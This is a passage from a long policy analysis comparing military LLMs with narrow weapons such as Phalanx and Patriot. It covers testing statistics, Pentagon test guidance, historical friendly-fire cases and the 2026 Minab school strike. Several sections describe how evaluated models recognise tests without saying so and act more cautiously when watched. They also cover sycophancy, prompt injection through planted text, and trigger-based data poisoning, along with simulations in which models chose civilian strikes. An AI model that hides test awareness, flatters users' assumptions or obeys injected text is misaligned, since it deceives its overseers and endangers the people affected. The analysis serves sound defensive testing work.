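Experience with one model may not carry over to its successor. In a neutral scenario run by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had an average escalation score of 20.9, while its successor, GPT-4, scored 9.8. They also tested a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm. Nuclear strikes made up 7% of that version's actions, while the ordinary version launched none. Developers adjust that kind of training for each release, and users can't inspect the change the way they could inspect an edited line in a gun's code.

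Chupilkin points out that commercial models accessed over the internet "can change without notice". A supplier can't change a copy on a classified network this way, but the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so officers may have little time to learn how each version behaves.

### From simulated crises to target lists

Ranking targets is a different task from deciding whether to start a war. The questions in crisis simulations are broad, with few facts and no agreed answer. A target list can come with written criteria, such as how many launchers a site holds, that leave less room for answers to vary. Shrivastava and colleagues found some support for this when they asked about a specific incident instead of the crisis as a whole. The answers became more consistent, probably because fewer responses made sense.

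The design of a simulation also strongly affects its results. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, whereas every model that Jensen and colleagues tested chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation. A game of many turns offers more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does, and Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Because the results differ so much, neither figure can be used to estimate how often a model would give reckless advice in a headquarters.

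The simulations show that random sampling, wording and the choice of model can each change military advice when the facts stay the same. These causes are also present when a model ranks targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which examined the strikes that models chose, found that the choice of model was the main predictor of legal and moral risk.

Ranking adds further problems. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a study of prioritising people for services such as housing, notes that LLM output can change with the order of the cases, the length of the list and the framing of the prompt. One remedy is to have the model compare two cases at a time and combine the results. Ranking 40 sites this way takes 780 comparisons, and these can contradict each other. For example, the model may put a depot above a bridge, the bridge above a radar, and the radar above the depot.

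If there are munitions for only six of the 40 sites, variation matters most around sixth place. A site far ahead of the others will make the list every time, but two nearly tied sites may swap places if someone pastes the reports in a different order. Staff could easily measure this by shuffling the sites, running the ranking 50 times and showing how often each site reached the top six. A commander would probably treat a site that made the top six in 27 runs differently from one that made it in all 50.

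### Fixed rules in a crowded environment

Defenders of LLMs can fairly reply that simple rules also surprise people. A friendly jet on the wrong course could meet all of Phalanx's criteria for a target, and the result could surprise the crew even though the software was working exactly as its engineers intended.

How often the gun falsely matches an aircraft to its target criteria depends largely on the surroundings. If one passing aircraft in 10,000 met the criteria by accident, a ship that encountered two aircraft a day would have about a 2% chance of at least one false match in 100 days. A ship with the same software in a busy strait, encountering 200 a day, would average two false matches over that period. UNIDIR's *Publications on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Military Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a study which concluded that autonomous systems will have some failures that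 are "impossible to anticipate".

Uncertainty about what a weapon will encounter is a good reason not to treat narrow weapons as predictable in every setting, but it is a weaker defence of LLMs. A Phalanx crew can't know which aircraft will appear, but it can work out in advance how the gun would respond to each one and plan accordingly. With a classifier or an LLM, people are uncertain both about what will appear and about how the software will respond.

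### What freezing a model can achieve

The other reply is that much of the variation in an LLM's behaviour comes from its users' choices. A headquarters could reduce it by keeping one version of a model and holding its settings constant.

| What staff fix | What this prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Changes in behaviour after an update | Any faults in that version |
| Prompt template | Differences in how officers phrase a question | Differences in the reports that fill the template |
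| Temperature zero, or the starting number ("seed") for the random draws | Random differences between runs | Rounding differences |
| Hardware, and an order of addition that ignores batch size | Rounding differences | Sensitivity to any change in the input |

These measures work. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change also slowed processing. In a separate test, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A headquarters could easily accept that delay for a target list, and investigators could later reproduce exactly what an officer had read.

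Freezing a model makes its output repeatable, but it doesn't make the model stable. Each new intelligence report is a new input, and one extra sentence in it might still change the advice. A frozen model also repeats its mistakes. If it wrongly describes a clinic as a command post, it will do so every time someone checks with the same prompt, and the repetition may make the description look more reliable than it is.

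Variation in a model's answers can be a useful warning. Shrivastava and colleagues cite earlier research in which inconsistent answers helped to reveal invented ones. If five officers ask the same question and three get "strike" while two get "wait", they learn that the model's scores for the two answers were probably close. At temperature zero, all five would get "strike" and would not see this. It would be sensible to keep the model version and prompt template fixed, sample several answers to each important question, and store the settings so anyone can reproduce the answers.

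## What testing can show

A headquarters can get the same answer twice by freezing its model, but someone has to test the model to estimate how often its answers are wrong.

Testers of a weapon start by defining the conditions in which troops will use it. They run the weapon in a sample of those conditions and compare each result with a known right answer. They infer from the failures how often the weapon will fail in service. To test a Phalanx, for example, they might fly target drones at the gun at various speeds and angles and in different weather. The result is easy to check because the gun either destroys the drone or doesn't. They would also need to fly aircraft past the ship to see whether the gun fires at them.

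### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the gun passes every trial. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, since a gun that fails once in 1,000 engagements has a 90% chance of passing 100 trials in a row. If the gun fails with probability p each time, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can be 95% confident that p is no higher than the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

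(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. After 3,000, they can be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. The last column of the table multiplies each rate by 2,000 uses, about the number of targets US forces hit in 96 hours during the fighting with Iran.

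| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 2,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The trials must also be independent samples of the conditions of use. If testers fire at 300 drones on one calm afternoon, they learn very little about how the weapon performs in storms. Similarly, if they send an LLM the same prompt 300 times, they learn how much its answers to that prompt vary, but almost nothing about how it handles other prompts.

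### A gun's conditions and an LLM's

Testers can come close to listing everything a gun will face. They might divide the possible attacks into 10 speeds, 12 directions, 5 heights and 5 kinds of weather, which makes 3,000 combinations. As few as 120 well-chosen trials can include every pair of conditions, such as each speed in each kind of weather.

Physics helps testers predict how a weapon will perform between the conditions they tested. A gun that hits targets flying at 250 and 350 metres a second will very probably hit one flying at 300. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the behaviour of physical systems generally changes smoothly within their limits, and engineers understand the exceptions. They know, for instance, that an aircraft's or shell's performance can change abruptly near the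 speed of sound.

The guidebook treats hand-written rules, like those in the Phalanx software, as "just software" that testers can check by standard methods. A tester can feed the software tracks just below and just above the minimum speed in its rules and see whether its decision changes at that speed.

Machine learning removes much of this help. The guidebook warns that standard test designs tend to make machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are, because the designs assume smooth behaviour between tested points. A classifier might recognise a launcher at noon and at dusk but fail in mid-afternoon light, and engineers usually have no theory for predicting where such a failure will occur.

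The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can estimate the average by sampling. To find the worst cases, they use red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make the system fail and using each result to choose the next input. Red-teaming can uncover a dangerous fault that thousands of random trials would miss, but testers can't use it to estimate a failure rate, because they chose the inputs to cause failures.

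An LLM makes the conditions of use much harder to define, because it accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, though nearly all of them are gibberish. But even a single intelligence report has 1,048,576 versions if it contains 20 details with two possible values each, such as whether a gate is open or shut. An officer would ignore most of the differences, but testers can't assume that an LLM will too, since one added sentence can change its advice.

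Users can also give an LLM new tasks. The guidebook notes that ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers. It concludes that testers may have to establish which other tasks a model can do reliably, as well as how well it does the one they specified. Testers of a Phalanx don't have this problem because users can't give it new tasks.

### When the test differs from the war

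A failure rate applies only to the mix of conditions that produced it. Suppose a classifier mislabels 0.1% of vehicles in clear air and 5% in smoke. In a test with smoke in 5% of the trials, it would fail 0.35% of the time. In a battle with smoke half the time, the same software would fail 2.55% of the time, about seven times as often. Testers could calculate the new rate in advance if they had recorded the rates for clear air and smoke separately. If they had never tested the classifier in smoke, they would have no data for estimating it.

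The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets requirements meant to keep operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems close to real use. Testers must hold a set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The set must represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar cases. After the system enters service, testers must be able to detect when its incoming data starts to change.

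The requirement for separate data would be hard to meet with a commercial LLM, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of public text. If testers ask about a well-known past air strike, the model may answer correctly because the inquiry's findings were in its training data. A correct answer therefore may not show how well the model would assess a future strike, for which no findings exist.

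Enemies also change the conditions on purpose. A classifier may fail on only 0.1% of ordinary pictures, but an enemy who finds, for example, a camouflage pattern that reliably fools it can paint that pattern on every vehicle. The failure rate on those vehicles could then approach 100%, even though the original test was sound. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles has this problem too, but an enemy usually has to build a different missile to exploit it.

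An LLM can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its pre-release tests, several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, cites the UK institute's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Testers therefore can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test.

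When Chupilkin told 20 models that they were in an alignment test, their average willingness to start a war fell by almost two-thirds. Merely suspecting a test may not change a model's answers, but if it has even part of that effect, a model could look more cautious in testing than it would be in a headquarters.

The 3/n bound applies only to the version that passed the trials, so testers have to start again from n = 0 with each new version. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models, they would have to repeat the trials often and quickly.

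### When people dispute the right answer

Estimating a model's failure rate from a sample also requires knowing which results were failures. Suppose three military lawyers review 100 strikes that a model proposed. They agree about 80, two of which they find unlawful, and disagree about the other 20. The failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 22%, depending on how many of the disputed strikes are unlawful. Running more trials would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not resolve the disagreement.

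Some legal tests avoid this problem by using only clear cases. A tester can give a model a clearly unlawful order, such as to bomb a hospital full of patients, and count how often it refuses. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, describes a 2025 study of this kind and argues that refusals alone may poorly predict how a model would behave in real conflicts, because these also involve many choices that are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful.

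Drinkall instead let the models choose. Each run simulated an air war among six invented countries over 14 turns, with one LLM playing all six. On each turn, each country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes, with five each on military targets, civilian targets such as a refugee camp or a hospital, and "dual-use" targets such as a port or a power plant, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

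| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |

The headline range of 16.7% to 66.7% is the share of runs in which at least one of the six countries attacked a civilian target, not the share of strikes that broke the law. If every country used all its actions, a run contained 252 choices, and civilian strikes made up about 0.4% of them for Gemini and 1.4% for Llama. A player choosing at random would have attacked civilian targets about 42 times per run. All three models therefore avoided such targets most of the time, but a headquarters that makes hundreds of choices would still receive some proposals to attack them.

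The civilian strikes are the clearest result, because deliberately attacking a refugee camp violates the legal principle of distinction, which requires armed forces to attack only military objectives. The dual-use strikes are harder to judge, because a strike on a railway station may be lawful if the military advantage is large enough compared with the expected harm to civilians. Drinkall counts these strikes as a legal grey zone rather than violations.

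Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks, which ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A benchmark with only one question per scenario would not detect this increase, but staff planning a campaign may well ask a model for advice over many days.

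The sample was small. Gemini's 16.7% is five runs out of 30, which is consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 35%. The gap between Gemini and Llama is unlikely to be due to chance, but the results for GPT-4o and Gemini are statistically indistinguishable. All 90 runs also used one basic crisis, so the test covered random variation in the models' output much more thoroughly than variation in the conditions of use.

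Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many kinds of strike may have encouraged aggression. The study also has no human baseline, so there is no way to tell whether officers in the same game would have done better. Developers have since released much more capable models. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a model on the Maven Smart System would propose an unlawful strike, but better evidence that models can differ widely on a legal test and that buyers should run one before choosing.

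Researchers have begun to build other tests of this kind. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on military decisions drawn from real conflicts, including simulated violations of the laws of war, with identifying details removed. They forbid the use of the benchmark for military deployment or tactical planning, so armed forces that want an acceptance test will have to write their own.

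### What the Pentagon tells its testers

The Pentagon distinguishes two kinds of testing. Developmental testing helps engineers find and fix faults while they build a system, and operational testing checks how the system performs with its users in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has recent guidance on both kinds of testing for AI, but very little of it deals with LLMs.

The Department of Defense's developmental guidebook of February 2025 describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves a fuller treatment to later editions. In September, the Department of Defense (2025) completed a separate guidebook for autonomous systems, but it is unlikely to cover an LLM that advises an officer, because such an LLM isn't an autonomous system.

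The operational manual goes further and excludes generative AI altogether. The Department of Defense wrote that it would update the manual once test procedures for such systems had matured. On that wording, the manual covers the image-recognition models in the Maven Smart System but not the LLM that interprets their detections. Test teams may still test the LLM, and other rules may require them to, but this manual gives them no procedure for doing so. Oddly, the manual does tell testers to plan for "hallucinations" (content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source), which people associate mainly with generative AI.

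In December 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released some guidance on managing the risks, a public toolkit to help officials apply an earlier memo on generative AI (CDAO, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). In the Stanford policy memo *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, Solomon argues that the United States still lacks clear, enforceable standards for testing military LLMs before deployment. She proposes that every model be red-teamed first and that an oversight committee keep a registry of the tests each one received. Even without a required passing score, a commander could use the registry to find out whether anyone had tested the model for the task at hand.

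### Cuts to the operational test office

The manual came from the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' tests of major weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office less than six months after it issued the manual.

The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justifies the cuts by citing an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions, which Hegseth said slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. It left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times (2025). Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded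 think tank* that the office also lost all the work it had commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that provided it with analysis and managed its test data.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the changes. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026) found that they streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and had to cover programs outside their expertise. They told GAO that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

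According to GAO, the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Over roughly the same period, it cut the list of programs it oversees from 265 to 173. Its workload still rose, from about three programs per civilian post to nearly four.

The military can still test LLMs despite the cuts, because the services have their own test agencies and the Pentagon's AI office also issues guidance on testing. But extending the manual to generative AI is specialist work, and the office responsible has about half its former civilian posts, so the cuts will very likely delay it.

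### Testing one bounded task

LLMs have a large advantage over guns in testing because each trial costs very little. Testers need a range, a target and ammunition for each trial of a gun, but they can put thousands of questions to an LLM overnight. The Department of Defense manual already tells testers of other AI to automate as much as possible.

If a headquarters used an LLM only to copy grid references out of incoming reports, ordinary software could check the output, because each reference has one correct value. At the slower speed that Thinking Machines Lab measured, a server could process 30,000 short reports in 21 minutes, whereas few guns will ever have that many live trials. If the model made no errors, testers could put the failure rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence. They could repeat the test for every new version, which would solve much of the problem of monthly updates.

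Most of the work in testing is establishing the right answers. An analyst who needs two minutes to find the correct reference in each report would need 1,000 hours for 30,000 reports. Testers could generate artificial reports with known references, which would take almost no analyst time, but these may lack the misspellings, mixed formats and contradictions of real ones. A sensible compromise would be to test each new version on 30,000 artificial reports and 3,000 real ones that analysts labelled once and kept secret from the developer.

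The Pentagon has paid for tests of limited tasks before. DefenseScoop (2024) reported in February that the Pentagon's AI office had given the company Scale AI a one-year contract to create test sets for LLMs. One planned use was organising the findings of after-action reports, in which units describe what went well or badly in an operation. That task is limited, but its right answers are less definite than a grid reference, because two officers might sensibly group the same findings differently.

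How much a good test record is worth therefore depends on the job.

| Job | Can testers define the conditions of use? | Do people agree on the right answer? | What a test can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx shoots at a missile | Nearly completely | Yes | Failure rate across the tested range, with physics filling the gaps |
| Image classifier labels launchers | Partly | Usually, if someone can check the vehicle | Failure rate on similar pictures |
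| LLM copies grid references | Partly | Yes | Failure rate on similar reports |
| LLM summarises forty reports | Poorly | On facts, but often not on what to leave out | Rate of factual errors |
| LLM ranks targets | Poorly | Only in clear cases | Rate of clear legal violations; agreement with chosen experts |

Testers could also have officers rank the same sites without seeing the model's list, then ask other officers to judge both lists without knowing which is which. This would provide the human baseline that Drinkall's study lacked. It would show which list experienced officers prefer, which is useful but doesn't establish which list is right.

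Testing that takes little effort works best when the platform limits the model to the task that testers examined. The model that copies grid references from reports will also answer if an officer asks it which site to strike first, and its record of 30,000 correct references gives no reason to trust that answer. The platform's builders could prevent this by having it accept only reports and return only grid references. If they let staff type other questions, they should log those questions so that testers can include them in the next test.

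## How each kind of system fails

Testing can reduce the errors a system makes in service, but it rarely eliminates them. The remaining harm depends largely on whether anyone notices an error in time, and on what stops it if nobody does. Narrow weapons have a long public record of failures, and official inquiries have explained several of the worst. LLMs are much newer to targeting, so few cases are public, and the best guide to their failures is how the models work.

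### Friendly objects that pass the gun's tests

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of ships that included the American battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal-coated fibres that reflects radar and can draw a missile off course. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode, and it locked on to the chaff and fired. Four of its rounds hit the Missouri, two to three miles away. Nobody died. One of the Iraqi missiles fell into the sea, and a British destroyer shot down the other.

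A chaff cloud soon drifts with the wind, so it should fail a test for fast-approaching objects, but it may have passed because it leaves its launcher at high speed. Both ships' defences worked as intended, and the problem came from using them side by side. The Jarrett's crew had an override, but Phalanx fires at least 50 rounds a second, so a burst can do its damage before anyone can use the override.

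A similar failure had occurred in October 1989, when the Phalanx on USS El Paso shot down a practice drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. Rounds hit the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

In June 1996, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target over the Pacific so that the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri could practise shooting at it. The ship's Phalanx gun shot down the A-6 instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. An aircraft and the target it tows fly the same course at the same speed, so a test based on movement can't distinguish them. The investigation found that the ship's gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the A-6 was clear of the gun's engagement zone.

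In all three cases, the crews saw no sign of trouble on the radar picture beforehand, and everyone knew about the error within seconds of the first shot. The gun's short range and small bursts limited the harm.

### Patriot and the rare error

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has a much longer range than a ship's gun. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

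The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, because of how it was flying. The Tornado's IFF, the coded reply that should have marked it as friendly, wasn't working. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew couldn't see what other units knew about the aircraft. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have.

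On April 2, a Patriot battery fired at what its software had classified as a ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Interference between neighbouring radars may have created the false track. By then, pilots had become wary of Patriot. On March 24, an American F-16 pilot had fired a missile at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, damaging the radar but hurting nobody.

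In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties and Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,500 friendly flights to each missile. The board pointed out that with so many chances to observe friendly aircraft, even a very improbable failure could cause a shootdown.

Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. If testers had flown 300 friendly aircraft past a battery with that failure rate, it would have had a better than 98% chance of making no errors. The fault was also nearly invisible to the crew, because their screen displayed a missile symbol like any other. An operator with a second source of information, such as a link to another radar, might have noticed the contradiction, but the battery that shot down the Tornado had no such link.

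### Correct data and a wrong conclusion

Operators sometimes make mistakes even when the software is right. On July 3, 1988, for example, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. But the Aegis system, which combined the ship's radars and weapons, recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian IFF code.

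Part of the confusion arose because an operator picked up a military code, apparently from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and linked it to the airliner. The displays also made altitude hard to follow, because the crew had to compare successive readings themselves to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The missile launch came about seven minutes after take-off.

The Navy's investigators called the crew's mistake "scenario fulfillment". Once people believed that an attack was under way, they unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. The correct altitude was available throughout, so the crew could have spotted the error in a way that the Patriot's crew could not have spotted the false missile. But nothing required anyone to recheck the altitude before firing, and the error couldn't be undone once the missile had hit. The recordings later let investigators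 compare the system's measurements with the crew's reports.

### Invented facts and old records

The crew of the Vincennes had accurate measurements but misinterpreted them. When a headquarters uses an LLM, the software may also interpret the data.

If staff ask an LLM to put 50 reports into a table with a location column, and one report mentions a launcher without saying where it was, the model may leave the cell blank or write a grid reference that appears in none of the reports. It can make this error because it generates likely text, and the most likely text in a location column is a location. A full military grid reference gives the distance east in metres as five digits, so changing the second digit by one moves the recorded position a kilometre.

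An invented reference looks exactly like a real one, and an officer will discover the error only by opening the report. Ordinary software can compare the reference in every row with the source and reject any that isn't there. A false claim like "the site has no regular civilian traffic" is much harder to catch, because it can't be disproved by checking a single string of digits.

An LLM can also mislead without inventing much. Suppose a database lists "Building 12, naval facility, last reviewed 2013", and the model writes, "Building 12 is part of an active naval facility." The model has added "active" and dropped the date. If three later reports copied their description from that old entry, the model might add that several sources agree. Someone reading only the summary would not know that the entry was last reviewed in 2013.

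This failure comes from old data, and a better-written summary makes it harder to notice. Platform builders can limit the harm by having ordinary software print the age of each record beside the summary, so that the warning doesn't depend on what the model includes. They can also stop a target from moving forward when its record is older than a set limit.

### Agreement with the user

Developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. As a result, LLMs tend to accept a user's assumptions, which researchers call sycophancy.

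An officer who asks a model, "What makes this building a command post?" has already assumed that it is one. The model may well list the antennas, guards and cars outside, which would also fit a police station or a ministry. The model might give a much more useful answer if the officer asked, "What could this building be, and what counts against each possibility?"

In this software-assisted form of scenario fulfilment, the officer starts with a belief, receives a fluent argument for it from the model, and may count that argument as independent support. This error is hard to spot within one conversation because the answer looks thorough. A colleague who asks the model a neutral question, without knowing what the first officer thinks, would have a better chance of exposing a disagreement. Staff can also test for this tendency in advance by asking about the same site twice, first assuming that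 it is military and then that it is civilian.

### Hostile text and poisoned data

An enemy could use planted text to mislead a headquarters that uses an LLM, much as it could use decoy transmitters to mislead a Harpy. The model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens, with no firm barrier between them, so text in a document can act as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An enemy who expects a web page or an intercepted message to reach the model could plant text in it intended to change the model's summary.

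In data poisoning, someone places misleading examples in a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular subject or phrase appears in its input. Ordinary tests may miss the fault because they are unlikely to contain that trigger.

Forged documents have always fooled human analysts too, but a forgery has to convince a person. Planted text only has to influence the model, so the staff may never read the page it was on, and the operator may see nothing odd in the result. The strongest protection is to restrict what the model can do after reading untrusted material. If it can only return a summary with links to its sources, an attack can still mislead a reader but can't add a site to the target list.

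In a June letter (Senator Gallego's office, 2026), Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption of AI against foreign manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. He also asked about friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. The second question is sensible because an enemy who can corrupt a recommendation may not need to break into a weapon.

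### One error, many targets

Ten analysts who each misjudge 1% of sites will mostly misjudge different ones. Together they would make about 20 errors across 2,000 sites, and the total would usually fall between 11 and 29.

One LLM with one prompt template can average the same number of errors but distribute them very differently. If there is a 1% chance that the template contains a fault that spoils every answer, and a 99% chance that it contains no fault, the expected number of errors in 2,000 targets is still 20, but the actual number will be either zero or 2,000. Most faults would fall between these extremes. For instance, if the model misreads an abbreviation that appears in 200 records, it may get all 200 wrong.

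Narrow weapons share faults too, since many Patriot batteries ran the same software in 2003. But a battery can hit only what flies within its range, and only until it runs out of missiles. A fault in a target list has no comparable limits, because other units supply the weapons.

One advantage of shared errors is that staff can correct them together. Once somebody finds the misread abbreviation, staff can search the logs for every affected record, which they couldn't do if ten tired analysts had each made a different mistake. This works only if the platform keeps the logs and somebody finds the fault before the strikes.

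### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian harm, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. At least 95 people were wounded.

The death toll in Iranian reports rose to 168 in the days after the strike. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County revised it to 156, including a six-month-old foetus. Some reports still give figures as high as 175. The Airwars count is probably the most reliable, because its researchers used dozens of sources to identify the dead by name and looked for independent confirmation of the names on the prosecutor's list.

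Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile and notes that the United States is the only country known to be using Tomahawks in this war. A Tomahawk flies itself to a target that people have chosen. The New York Times (2026) found signs of a precision strike, so the missiles probably went where their planners had sent them, and the failure was in the choice of target.

The school building had once been part of the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. Satellite images examined by the Washington Post showed separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017 (article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

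An American analyst flagged the change to the building in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. A US official quoted in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) said the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school.

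Commanders may still have had a warning. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said they did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. Both accounts rest on the same anonymous sources. If the sources are right, commanders knew they were relying on old information, even though they didn't know the building was a school.

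Staff cuts may have played a part. A former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had shrunk the center, which stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. Senator Mark Kelly said he understood that CENTCOM's own team for reducing civilian harm had gone from ten people to one (*In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, Senator Kelly's office). The cuts can't have caused the wrong entry, which was years older, but a larger staff would have had a better chance of finding it.

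### What officials have found

In March, a US official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026), and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. The government has not formally accepted responsibility. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told a House committee in May that his staff had reviewed 39 reported strikes on schools and healthcare facilities. Only the one in Minab "correlated" with an American strike (Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*). Cooper also said that the school stood on an active Revolutionary Guard cruise missile base and that this made the case "more complex than the average strike" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

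The investigators sent their findings to CENTCOM in April. By early July, according to Cohen, the Pentagon had not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts examine all relevant imagery and other evidence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that CENTCOM needed more time because the failures went back years. In a July interview, President Trump accepted that old intelligence might have led to the strike but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

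In a July 2026 letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon why the school had stayed on the target list after the analyst's warning. The Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). No release has been reported since.

### AI's part in the Minab strike

Two months into the war, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cited senior officials who said the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Bloomberg has since reported that Maven recommended the site in Minab.

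Other accounts give AI a much smaller role. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and people familiar with the campaign said that the Guard compound would have been a planned target, probably from a list that people had built up over decades, and that the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not been decisive.

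These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People could have left a wrong entry in the database, and Maven could then have recommended the site based on that entry. In that case, the original error was human, and the software passed it on and assigned the site a priority.

It is unknown whether an LLM ever read or summarised the entry, whether Maven's recommendation moved the site up the list, or whether planners would have struck it that day anyway. Several news organisations reported from different sources that the data was outdated, so the evidence for that is strong. The evidence that AI changed the outcome is weak, and only the unpublished report or the platform's logs could show whether it did.

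### When a more accurate system causes more errors

The number of wrongful strikes to expect is the error rate multiplied by the number of targets struck:

wrongful strikes = error rate × targets

Suppose a staff working by hand strikes 50 targets a day and 2% of them are wrong. New software cuts the error rate to 1%.

| System | Targets a day | Error rate | Wrongful strikes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
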